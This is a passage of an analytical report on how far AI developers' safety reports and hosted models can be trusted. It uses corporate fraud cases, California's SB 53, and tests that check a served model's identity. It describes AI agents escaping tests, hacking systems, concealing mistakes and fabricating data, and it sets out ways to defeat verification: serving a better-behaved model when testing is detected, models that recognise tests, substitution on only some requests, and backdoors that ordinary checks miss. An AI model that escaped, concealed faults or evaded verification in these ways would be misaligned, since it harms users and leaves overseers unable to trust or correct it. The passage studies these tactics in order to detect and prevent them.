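Prosecutors never proved that any particular individual set out to deceive the FAA. In 2022 a jury acquitted the only Boeing pilot to stand trial, whose lawyers had argued that the company's engineers did not tell him about the change to MCAS. In a large company, the people who know about a danger may not be the ones who talk to the inspector, so an inspector who relies on the company's description can be misled even by a spokesperson who believes it.

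The criminal case against Boeing itself ended without a trial. In 2025 the Justice Department agreed to drop its conspiracy charge in return for $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety and quality. The deal also let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant (Fortune, 2025), whereas Volkswagen had to accept an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", but held that he had no authority to reject it. An appeals court upheld his decision on 31 March 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026) and declined in May to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

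### The cigarette companies

In January 1954 the leading American cigarette companies published an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. They said they believed their products were not harmful to health and promised to support research into the question. For decades they denied there was proof that smoking caused disease. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

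The US government sued the major tobacco companies in 1999. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had known for decades that their public statements were false. A chemist at R.J. Reynolds reviewed the research in 1953 and reported that clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1963, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. Kessler concluded that the companies had sold cigarettes "with zeal, with deception, with a single-minded focus on their financial success". An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009.

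Kessler also found that the companies had promoted "light" cigarettes as less harmful while knowing that they probably were not. The official tar and nicotine figures came from a machine that puffed in a fixed way. People who switched to light cigarettes tended to puff harder or more often, or to cover the ventilation holes in the filter, so they took in more tar than the machine measured. The cigarettes did not need to detect the test to get low readings. A product can score well on a fairly run test because people use it differently outside the test, and its maker may be the first to know that they do.

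Outsiders discovered the harm long before they could prove the deception. In 1950, British and American researchers published strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. They had compared the smoking habits of patients with and without the disease, so they needed nothing from the companies. Proof of what the companies knew came mostly from their own documents, which became public about 40 years after the Frank Statement, through a leak in 1994 and lawsuits in the following years. The medical research was enough for a smoker deciding whether to quit, but a court deciding whether the companies had committed fraud needed the documents.

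### Four forms of misreporting

The companies in these cases had to control different things to mislead people, so different kinds of evidence would have bypassed their control.

| Form of misreporting | What the company has to control | Evidence that gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Rigging the test, as Volkswagen did | How the product behaves when someone tests it | Measurements in ordinary use, or inspection of the software |
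| Reporting selectively, as in the antidepressant trials | Which results reach the public | A complete list of tests, made before anyone knows the results |
| Withholding facts from the inspector, as Boeing did | What the inspector knows about the product | The inspector's own examination of the product |
| Publicly denying private knowledge, as the cigarette companies did | What outsiders can prove that the company knew | Independent studies of the harm, and internal documents |

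A company can combine several of these methods. Volkswagen rigged the test, misled the inspectors who questioned the results, and then publicly denied that its larger engines had the same problem.

An AI developer could misreport in each of these ways. It could serve a better-behaved model to anyone who seemed to be testing it, or publish five good results out of 20. It could let an outside laboratory examine a model without mentioning that the model had recently changed, or announce that it knew of no serious faults when its staff had found some. The hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' records would need different evidence in each case. For example, a complete list of the developer's tests would reveal the 15 missing results, but would not show whether the developer had rigged the five it published.

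### How common is corporate fraud?

Four exposed scandals cannot show how many companies deceive people, because court judgments cover neither companies that reported their results honestly nor those that were never caught. In *How Pervasive is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales tried to estimate how many companies commit securities fraud, which means deceiving investors, without being caught.

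Their method relied on the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited the energy company Enron. Andersen's other clients had to hire new auditors, and regulators, investors and journalists had reason to look at these companies more closely, so a fraud at one of them was more likely than usual to be discovered.

Let *F* be the share of companies that commit fraud and *c* the chance that a fraud comes to light in normal times. Outsiders see only the detected frauds, which are a share *F* × *c* of all companies. Suppose that fraud was just as common among Andersen's former clients, but that each of their frauds had a higher chance *a* of coming to light. Dividing the detected share at other companies by the detected share at Andersen's former clients gives

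(F × c) / (F × a) = c / a.

The unknown *F* cancels out. Since *a* is a probability, it is at most 1, so *c* is at most this ratio. Dyck and colleagues found that the ratio was about one third, so at least two thirds of frauds normally stay hidden. They scaled up the number of detected frauds to match and estimated that 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%.

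Andersen's clients may not have been typical. If Andersen was a lenient auditor, its clients may have committed more fraud than other companies, and the method would exaggerate how much fraud stays hidden elsewhere. Dyck and colleagues looked for earlier differences between the two groups and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. But comparing earlier frauds is a weak check because it can include only those that somebody had detected.

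Some of the frauds in the study are also allegations from shareholders' lawsuits, which companies often settle without admitting anything. *Proxies and Databases in Financial Misconduct Research* (Karpoff, Koester and colleagues, 2017) showed that results in this field can depend on which of four popular databases a researcher uses. Dyck and colleagues' figure fell from 14.5% in a 2013 draft to 10% in the published version. The exact percentage therefore seems less reliable than the broader conclusion that serious fraud is neither rare nor the norm among large companies, and that most of it goes undetected.

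Securities fraud also differs from lying about safety, and a company can do either one without the other. Investors have auditors, analysts and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) looking out for them, but the hospital may have nobody comparable.

To judge how far to trust a clean report, the hospital needs to know how often companies deceive when the truth would hurt them, which is harder to find out than how often they deceive overall. Companies with a fault to hide have more reason to deceive than others, so even a reliable overall figure for AI developers would not be enough. If the deceivers were exactly those developers with a faulty model, every faulty model would get a clean report, and the hospital would learn nothing from it.

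### Does the comparison with AI hold?

In some ways an AI developer could misreport more easily than Volkswagen did. Thompson and colleagues could drive a car on the road with their own instruments in the boot, and Volkswagen had no way of knowing. A served model runs on computers operated by the developer or its partners, so the developer may be able to see the test questions and can change the model from one day to the next. Some models may also learn to recognise tests without being programmed to, which could give a dishonest developer the benefit of a defeat device without anyone having to write one or mention it in an email.

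Regulators could also compare their measurements with a legal limit for NOx, in grams. A hospital has no such limit for errors in summaries, so a developer that writes its own definition of a severe error can often improve its reported results without saying anything false.

The harm from a bad model may also be hard to see. The problem with the 737 MAX came to light because aircraft crashed and investigators recovered the flight data, about two years after Boeing's pilots learned of it. Nobody could see the extra NOx from a Volkswagen, and the cars were on sale for years before anyone measured it on the road. An allergy missing from a patient's summary is more like the NOx, because the doctor who reads the summary may never learn of the omission.

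In other ways, deception is harder in AI. Measuring a car's exhaust on the road took special equipment and tens of thousands of dollars, but anyone with an account can question a model and save the answers. Volkswagen also gained from having two modes, because the dirtier one let it sell cars that customers wanted. An AI developer has less to gain from a second, worse-behaved model unless good behaviour makes the product slower, more expensive or less useful. If good behaviour has none of these drawbacks, the developer could serve the better-behaved model to everyone.

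A developer also can't conceal a fault it doesn't know about. Volkswagen's managers knew what their software did because their engineers had designed it, but an AI developer may have missed many of the faults that worry the hospital.

The Volkswagen case suggests that a large deception can last even when many employees know about it. Engineers objected to the defeat device in 2006, and again before a senior manager approved the steering-wheel check in 2013. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi later deleted thousands of documents when the scheme was about to come out. Yet the plea agreement records no employee who revealed it to American regulators before August 2015. By then, the regulators already had the road tests and were refusing to accept Volkswagen's explanations. Insiders are more likely to disclose a deception, and their disclosure is more useful, when outsiders already have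 evidence of their own.

### What compulsory registration changed

The main remedy for selective reporting of drug trials was to make companies register trials before they knew the results. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials that had been registered in advance. A 2007 US law made public registration compulsory for many trials and required companies to publish basic results.

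A 2022 follow-up by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, also called *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, studied 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials. Of the 15 that were not positive, they reported seven (47%) in a way that agreed with the FDA, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Journals overstated the newer drugs' average benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10 for the older drugs.

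The improvement varied by drug. For two of the drugs, journals reported every trial accurately. For a third, vilazodone, journals included both favourable trials but none of the five unfavourable ones, so a doctor who searched them would have found only successes.

The follow-up lists which trials had an entry in a public registry. Journals accurately reported six of the eight unfavourable trials that had an entry, but only one of the seven that did not. This is what one would expect if registration improves reporting. However, the numbers are small, and five of the seven unregistered trials were of vilazodone, so the difference may have more to do with that drug's sponsors than with registration.

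Turner and colleagues think that the new rules played a major part in the improvement, but add that lawsuits, critical research and changing attitudes might have brought much of it about anyway. Officials had hardly enforced the 2007 law and left more than $5 billion in fines uncollected. The results suggest that a registration rule can help even when enforcement is weak, but also that about half of the unfavourable trials were still not reported accurately.

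The FDA had long had a full record of the trials, because it could refuse to approve a drug. Regulators had similar power over Volkswagen, which confessed only after they threatened to keep its 2016 models off the market. A public registry gave doctors and researchers some of the information that the FDA already had, but companies could sell a drug without first showing them that information.

An AI registry could work in a similar way. Before testing a model, a developer would list the tests it planned to run and say how it would score them. Readers could then see if a result was missing or if the developer had changed its definition of a severe error. The registry would not reveal a rigged test, and somebody would still have to check whether a test was relevant to hospitals.

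A developer could also get around such a registry more easily than a drug company can. A large drug trial takes months and involves hundreds of patients and many doctors, so a company can hardly run one in secret first to see how it will turn out. A developer can often run a test on its own computers overnight, register it the next morning if the model passed, and then run it again for the record. To prevent this, someone other than the developer would have to choose the questions and keep them secret until the test began.

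## How far can AI developers' own reports be relied on?

AI developers have a shorter record than carmakers or cigarette companies, and no court has set out what they knew about their models and when, as Judge Kessler did for the tobacco industry. The evidence on how honestly they report comes from leaderboards, journalists, former employees, lawsuits and the companies' own disclosures. Some of it is established fact, but much is still allegation.

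### A leaderboard score for a different model

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it announced a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. That score put the model in second place, but Meta had entered an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation and released the weights of a different version. The released version ranked 32nd once visitors had voted on it, as Kyle Wiggers reported in TechCrunch's *Meta's vanilla Maverick AI model ranks below rivals on a popular chat benchmark* (2025).

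Nobody disputes that the two versions differed, and Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental one, though LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer. It is less certain that Meta meant to mislead anyone. The company also denied a separate rumour that it had trained its models on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests. LeCun was in a good position to hear about this, but he had not led the team that built Llama 4, and he had left Meta to start his own company.

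A company could also raise its score by entering many versions and publishing the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that LMArena let some companies do this in private, and that Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Scores depend partly on luck, because visitors ask different questions and have different tastes. Suppose a company enters 27 equally good versions, and luck shifts each score with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points too high, even if every vote is honest. LMArena disputed the study's findings and said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since 2024.

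As with the antidepressant trials, readers saw a genuine result without the ones that the company had set aside.

### Late and missing safety reports

Developers usually publish a safety report, called a system card or model card, with each major model. In 2025 several of these reports came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, calling it experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a report, saying it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

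California has since made such reports compulsory. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers must publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model, which the law defines as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise the results of their catastrophic risk assessments.

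Each company writes its own framework and can break the law by not following it. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has several times accused OpenAI of doing this. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the first accusation, which concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. The watchdog argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such independence.

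The second dispute is easier for an outsider to follow. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework in which it promised to rate each new model on a scale of one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reported that none of OpenAI's next three major releases came with these ratings. OpenAI had assessed the models under an older framework that, according to the Midas Project, didn't cover loss of control. The company said it was "confident" it had complied with the law, SB 53. Anyone can check from the published documents that the ratings are missing, but a court would have to decide whether leaving them out broke the law.

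No court was known to have ruled on any of these accusations by early December 2026. When Nolan asked in February, the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

### Why an admission is stronger evidence than a reassurance

In 2026 developers also published much that reflected badly on them. In July, hundreds of AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks independently) escaped from an OpenAI test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI disclosed the escape that month. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published six more cases of misbehaviour in September, the first under a new disclosure framework. They included attempts to conceal mistakes and fabricate data, according to *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*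 (Hürriyet Daily News). By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents between July and September in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it called the models' behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to their developer's intentions, though it could have blamed only a faulty test set-up.

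Lawyers call a damaging statement about oneself an admission against interest. It is strong evidence because people would rarely make one falsely. The invented figures used earlier for clean reports assume that 20% of developers are deceivers and that honest ones miss 10% of faults. On those figures, a faulty model gets a clean report 28% of the time and a sound model always does, so a clean report multiplies the odds that the model is sound by only 1 ÷ 0.28, or about 3.6.

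Now suppose a developer admits to a serious fault. Honest developers find and report a fault in 72% of faulty models (80% × 90%). If developers mistakenly admitted to a fault in 1 in 1,000 sound models, an admission would multiply the odds of a fault by 0.72 ÷ 0.001, or 720. This would raise a 10% chance of a fault to almost 99%. Even a reader who thought half of all developers were deceivers would put the chance at about 98%.

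The same reasoning doesn't show that the developer admitted everything. A company that knew of 40 incidents could publish accurate reports of only the 19 mildest.

An admission is also weaker evidence of a company's honesty if the truth was about to come out anyway. Hugging Face noticed the July attack and told OpenAI, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet. OpenAI's disclosure of a breach of an Australian government website is better evidence of candour, because the Australian authorities don't seem to have noticed the breach until OpenAI told them. Even then, OpenAI may have acted partly from fear, since California had opened a formal investigation in August and other victims might have found traces in their records.

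### How long disclosure takes

An OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending hacked into a portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what followed, largely from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
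|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieved public and non-public data from the portal. | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after reviewing "billions" of test and training runs. | 54 at most |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare, using an address for tip-offs from the public. | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff noticed the email. | 84 |
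| 15 September | The agency confirmed the weakness in its website. | 88 |

OpenAI may have been unaware of the breach for up to 54 days, but it then waited at least 29 days to tell the agency. The first delay suggests poor monitoring, while the second suggests a slow or reluctant decision to report the breach, so they need different remedies. The government was also slow, taking nine days from OpenAI's email to inform the prime minister's office. In Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), the Associated Press reported that the prime minister had complained that OpenAI took too long. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

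Anthropic took two months to detect and report a smaller case. In July one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police, who had marked the tip as spam, called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Forlini likewise found that OpenAI had rated two of its October cases "critical" but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened.

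As far as anyone has shown, these companies eventually told the truth about what they had found, but they often took months to do so. If the hospital's model began leaving out allergies in June and the developer announced the fault in September, doctors would have worked from faulty summaries all summer. A developer's disclosures are therefore more useful to a hospital choosing its next model than to one that needs a warning about the model it already uses.

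### What the companies may have left out

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. It also alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies. No court has yet tested these claims. Johnson (2026) asked OpenAI for comment, but *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* includes no reply.

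According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of the 19 published cases was one of these, OpenAI had published fewer than a quarter of them. The comparison is rough, because one case may involve several losses of control and the two counts may use different definitions. OpenAI may also have judged many of the others too minor to publish.

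The dispute is partly about who gets to make that judgement. California had served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, in late September (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is true, even a regulator with legal powers could not find out how complete the public list was.

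Outsiders could estimate how many incidents a developer has not published if they had an independent list of incidents. Suppose website owners searched their own records and found 10 incidents involving the developer's agents, four of which the developer had already published. If those 10 were typical, the developer would be publishing about 40% of its incidents, and 19 published incidents would imply about 48 in all. The true total would probably be higher, because a developer has more reason to publish incidents that others might discover.

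Some things are missing from safety reports because nobody looked for them. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care (reported in The News International, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). He also told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

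Robinson's criticism, as these outlets reported it, was about a lack of care, not dishonesty. Carelessness still makes the reports less reliable, because a hurried team can honestly report finding no serious fault when it hasn't searched for long enough. Robinson's account is more credible than a rival's would be because he had led the work he was criticising. Outsiders have also disputed a company's judgement of its own risks, as the evaluator METR did with a report by Anthropic.

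### What a false statement can cost

A developer has less reason to lie if lying is likely to hurt it more than help it. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and forbids large developers to misstate how they follow their own frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception late in the bill's passage.

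The law also covers fewer statements than its title suggests. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It would not ordinarily cover a false claim about how often a model leaves allergies out of summaries. The hospital would have to rely on general consumer law, as Texas did against Pieces Technologies.

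SB 53's rules on incidents are narrow too. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, but most types of incident count only if they cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. The state said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Even when a developer must report an incident, the hospital won't see the report, because the law exempts these reports from public-records requests. From 2027 the state will publish only anonymous summaries.

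A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum article *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that a ban on false statements rewards companies for saying nothing. The law's compulsory reports limit that, since a large developer can't lawfully skip its assessment of catastrophic risk. But it can still disclose no more than the law requires, and it may redact trade secrets from what it publishes.

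*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on the press, tips from insiders and the Attorney General's suspicions. Events in 2026 largely confirmed this. A watchdog found the missing ratings by reading OpenAI's documents, and a victim discovered the July attack. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the law's approach as a way to gather evidence while the technology changes quickly, but argues that California should ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

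California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and its title page doesn't name SB 53. The unfair-competition law lets the state sue over any misleading business practice, including statements unrelated to catastrophic risk.

The European Union can impose much larger fines. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to businesses that build on them, and developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so for incorrect or misleading answers to its formal requests and, unlike SB 53, the Act also expressly penalises incomplete ones. These powers took effect only on 2 August 2026, which left little time for an investigation to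 end in a fine by December.

Securities law applies to developers that sell shares to the public, as Anthropic first did in November 2026. An American company that makes a materially false statement in the document offering its shares can be liable to investors even if it didn't know the statement was false. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. Neither case concerned a safety report on a model. A fault in a model can also harm patients without investors losing money, and securities law then gives the hospital little help.

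### Protection for people who speak up

Employees can sometimes see what a company has left out, but they may have a lot to lose by revealing it. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024), Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or else risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released former employees from the promise.

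SB 53 forbids developers from silencing or punishing "covered employees" who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If an employee shows that their report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to anyone who makes one.

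SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported criticism that late amendments had narrowed this group, and the Assembly's analysis confirms that legislators removed contractors from it. Other employees can use California's general whistleblower law to report breaches. SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to journalists or hospitals. The EU's whistleblower rules, which have covered the AI Act since August 2026, also protect people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act.

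### Reputation

Damage to its reputation can hurt a company faster than a court can. LMArena changed its rules within days of the Llama 4 dispute, and the score Meta had advertised became an embarrassment. But customers can react only to what they hear about, and they may punish a company as harshly for honestly admitting a problem as for a lie that someone else exposed. OpenAI's disclosures led to months of bad headlines, and California's complaint cited the company's own count of more than 80 incidents. A competitor that had searched less thoroughly, or published less, would have looked safer.

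A hospital should not favor the AI developer that has published the fewest incidents. A short list may mean that the models behave well, that the company has not looked for incidents, or that it has not published all it found, and the hospital can't tell which from the list alone. It would learn more by asking each developer how it searches for incidents, who else can see the full list, and how soon the contract would require it to tell customers about an incident.

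## Is the model that was tested the model that answers users?

Even a thorough and honest test may tell the hospital's doctors nothing if a different model writes their summaries.

Readers of a financial audit rarely face this problem. In their 2024 slides, *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?*, Garg, Goel and colleagues point out that an accountant certifies a balance sheet and everyone then sees the same balance sheet. An investor can therefore check her copy against the auditor's. An AI auditor certifies a model, but users see only answers. A doctor reading a summary on a screen, for example, has nothing to compare it with and has to assume that the certified model produced it.

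### How a served model comes to differ

The company that runs a model for users is its host. The host may be the developer or a company that had no part in training the model, such as a cloud company that rents an open-weight model to a hospital. Either kind of host may serve something different from the model the laboratory tested.

| What the host does | Why it might do so |
|---|---|
| Compresses the model by storing its weights less precisely | To run it on fewer or cheaper chips |
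| Updates the model without changing its name | To fix faults or add abilities |
| Routes some questions to a smaller model | To save money on easy questions |
| Changes the system prompt or the filters | To suit new customers or rules |
| Reuses stored answers to similar questions | To save computing power |
| Adds a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text | To recognise its own output later |
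| Gets the settings wrong that control how the model picks words | By accident |
| Serves a cheaper model under a better one's name | To pocket the difference in price |

Only the last of these is always deceptive, though a host can also conceal any of the others. The host's motive makes little difference to the hospital's patients. A compressed model might be nearly as accurate as the original on average but leave out allergies more often.

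### Comparing two sets of answers

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. A verifier therefore has to compare many answers from the served model with many from a trusted reference copy. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test with a known rate of false alarms.

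The tester sends the same questions to both models and scores how similar the answers are. Let *S* be the average similarity of two answers to the same question. The distance between the models is

D = S(reference, reference) + S(served, served) − 2 × S(reference, served).

Suppose a question can only be answered "yes" or "no", and two answers score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The reference model answers yes 70% of the time and the served model 50%. Two reference answers then match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, two served answers with probability 0.50, and one answer from each model with probability 0.50. The distance is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. It would be zero if the models answered yes equally often. For longer answers, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two texts have the same character.

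Chance alone can make *D* larger than zero in a real sample. To find out how much larger, the tester can mix all the answers together, deal them at random into two piles and recalculate *D*, many times. If fewer than 1% of these deals produce a *D* as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the models differ. An honest host then has about a 1% chance of being falsely accused, so a hospital that ran the test daily would get three or four false alarms a year.

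The test can also miss a real difference. Gao and colleagues tried it on models that they had compressed or watermarked themselves. With about 250 answers from each side and a false-alarm rate of 5%, its median detection rate was 77.4%. It did much worse when the only change was storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32. It detected swaps between unrelated models every time, but swaps between some closely related models in Meta's Llama family only about three quarters of the time. It also usually detected a small amount of further training, even when the training used computer code and the test questions were passages from Wikipedia.

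In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company serves one model) run by nine companies. All the endpoints served Llama models whose weights Meta had published, so the researchers could run the reference copy themselves. Testing each endpoint cost less than a dollar. Eleven of the 31 differed from the published weights. One Perplexity endpoint differed from the Llama model it was supposed to serve about as much as that model differed from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would affect the answers.

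These results are more than two years old and show only that the endpoints differed, not why or whether they were worse. On a set of programming problems, larger distances were only moderately correlated with larger differences in accuracy. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and the paper discloses this. The code is public and the test is cheap, so readers who doubt the results can repeat it.

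Unofficial resellers seem to be a greater danger. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied services that resell access to well-known models without saying how they obtain it. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of the services. Eleven endpoints failed an identity check, and three more gave answers noticeably unlike the official ones. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google's own service but only about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a failed check suggests, but doesn't prove, that a reseller substituted another model, and that a service that passes one week may change its model the next.

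### Hosts that try to avoid detection

A host that cheats can make these tests much weaker. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which presents a way to identify models from the first word or part of a word in their answers, considers three kinds of dishonest host. Some substitute a model and never look at the questions. Others recognise known test questions and send those to the genuine model. The most determined try to imitate the genuine model's pattern of answers. Unpublished questions help against a host that recognises known ones, but less against a good imitation.

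A host can also substitute a cheaper model only some of the time. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that tests based only on a model's text often miss both this and compression. Partial substitution is hard to detect because *D* shrinks to *s*² times its full value when a host uses the cheaper model for a random share *s* of requests. In the yes-or-no example, a host that cheated on 10% of requests would reduce the distance from 0.08 to 0.0008, which a tester could easily mistake for chance. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a newer test for resellers that tries to detect substitution and estimate the share of requests affected. The study used 16 models from 10 families.

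*Trust from afar* (2026) examines how many questions a verifier needs to distinguish a trusted copy of GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, from altered versions. Some versions had been compressed or trained further, one had a backdoor that made it misbehave when its input contained a secret trigger, and another setup switched between models. Detection depended more on the choice of questions than on the kind of alteration. Questions made of repeated words did not detect the switching setup, but a single question of a more varied kind did. The backdoored model passed every ordinary set of questions. One question written with knowledge of the trigger was enough to catch it, but a hospital would not normally have that knowledge.

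The study concludes that no statistical test alone can rule out that a host switches models during testing. It proposes attaching a zero-knowledge proof to each answer to show that a particular model produced it, but *zkGPT* took nearly 25 seconds to produce such a proof even for GPT-2.

It takes less computation to check only a few answers after the host has given them, when the host can no longer change how it produced them. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the host keeps records of its computations, and the client later picks parts of them to verify inside protected hardware. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) audits a small fraction of requests without such hardware, and reports that this reduces the number of requests a host can handle by less than 1%.

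Suppose a host gives 5% of requests to a cheaper model and a client checks 100 past requests at random. If the check never fails, the chance of catching at least one substitution is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If the host substituted only one request in 10,000, the chance would be about 1%. Random checks work well against a host that wants to save money, since it has to cheat often to save much. They would be unlikely to catch a host that swapped models for a handful of chosen requests. The host also has to agree to the checks, whereas Gao and colleagues could run their test without anyone's permission.

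### When no outsider has a copy

Gao and colleagues could download the genuine model to use as a reference. If a developer keeps a model's weights private, a verifier has to find another reference, and that choice determines whom the test can catch.

*One Token Is Enough* allows the reference answers to come from the developer's own service. Comparing a reseller's answers with these can show that the reseller is serving a different model, but it can't show that the developer itself has been serving a different model from the one in its safety report, because the reference answers would come from that different model too.

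If the hospital saved several hundred of the model's answers during its trial, it could also repeat the same questions each month and run the statistical test on the old and new answers. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) reports a simple check of this kind on the model behind Apple's cloud service, which the researchers studied between December 2025 and early March 2026. They repeated some of their requests and got the same results, although Apple had announced a new model in January. Such a check can reveal a silent update, but it can't reveal that the developer has been serving the wrong model from the start, because the old and new answers would match.

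A trusted auditor could instead collect the reference before the model goes on sale. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes that an auditor prepare secret test material in advance for each model a host claims to offer. The auditor later checks the short reasoning summaries that many services show with their answers, without further access to the host's computers. The hospital then has to trust the auditor to keep the material secret and to have collected the reference from the genuine model.

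### Asking the hardware

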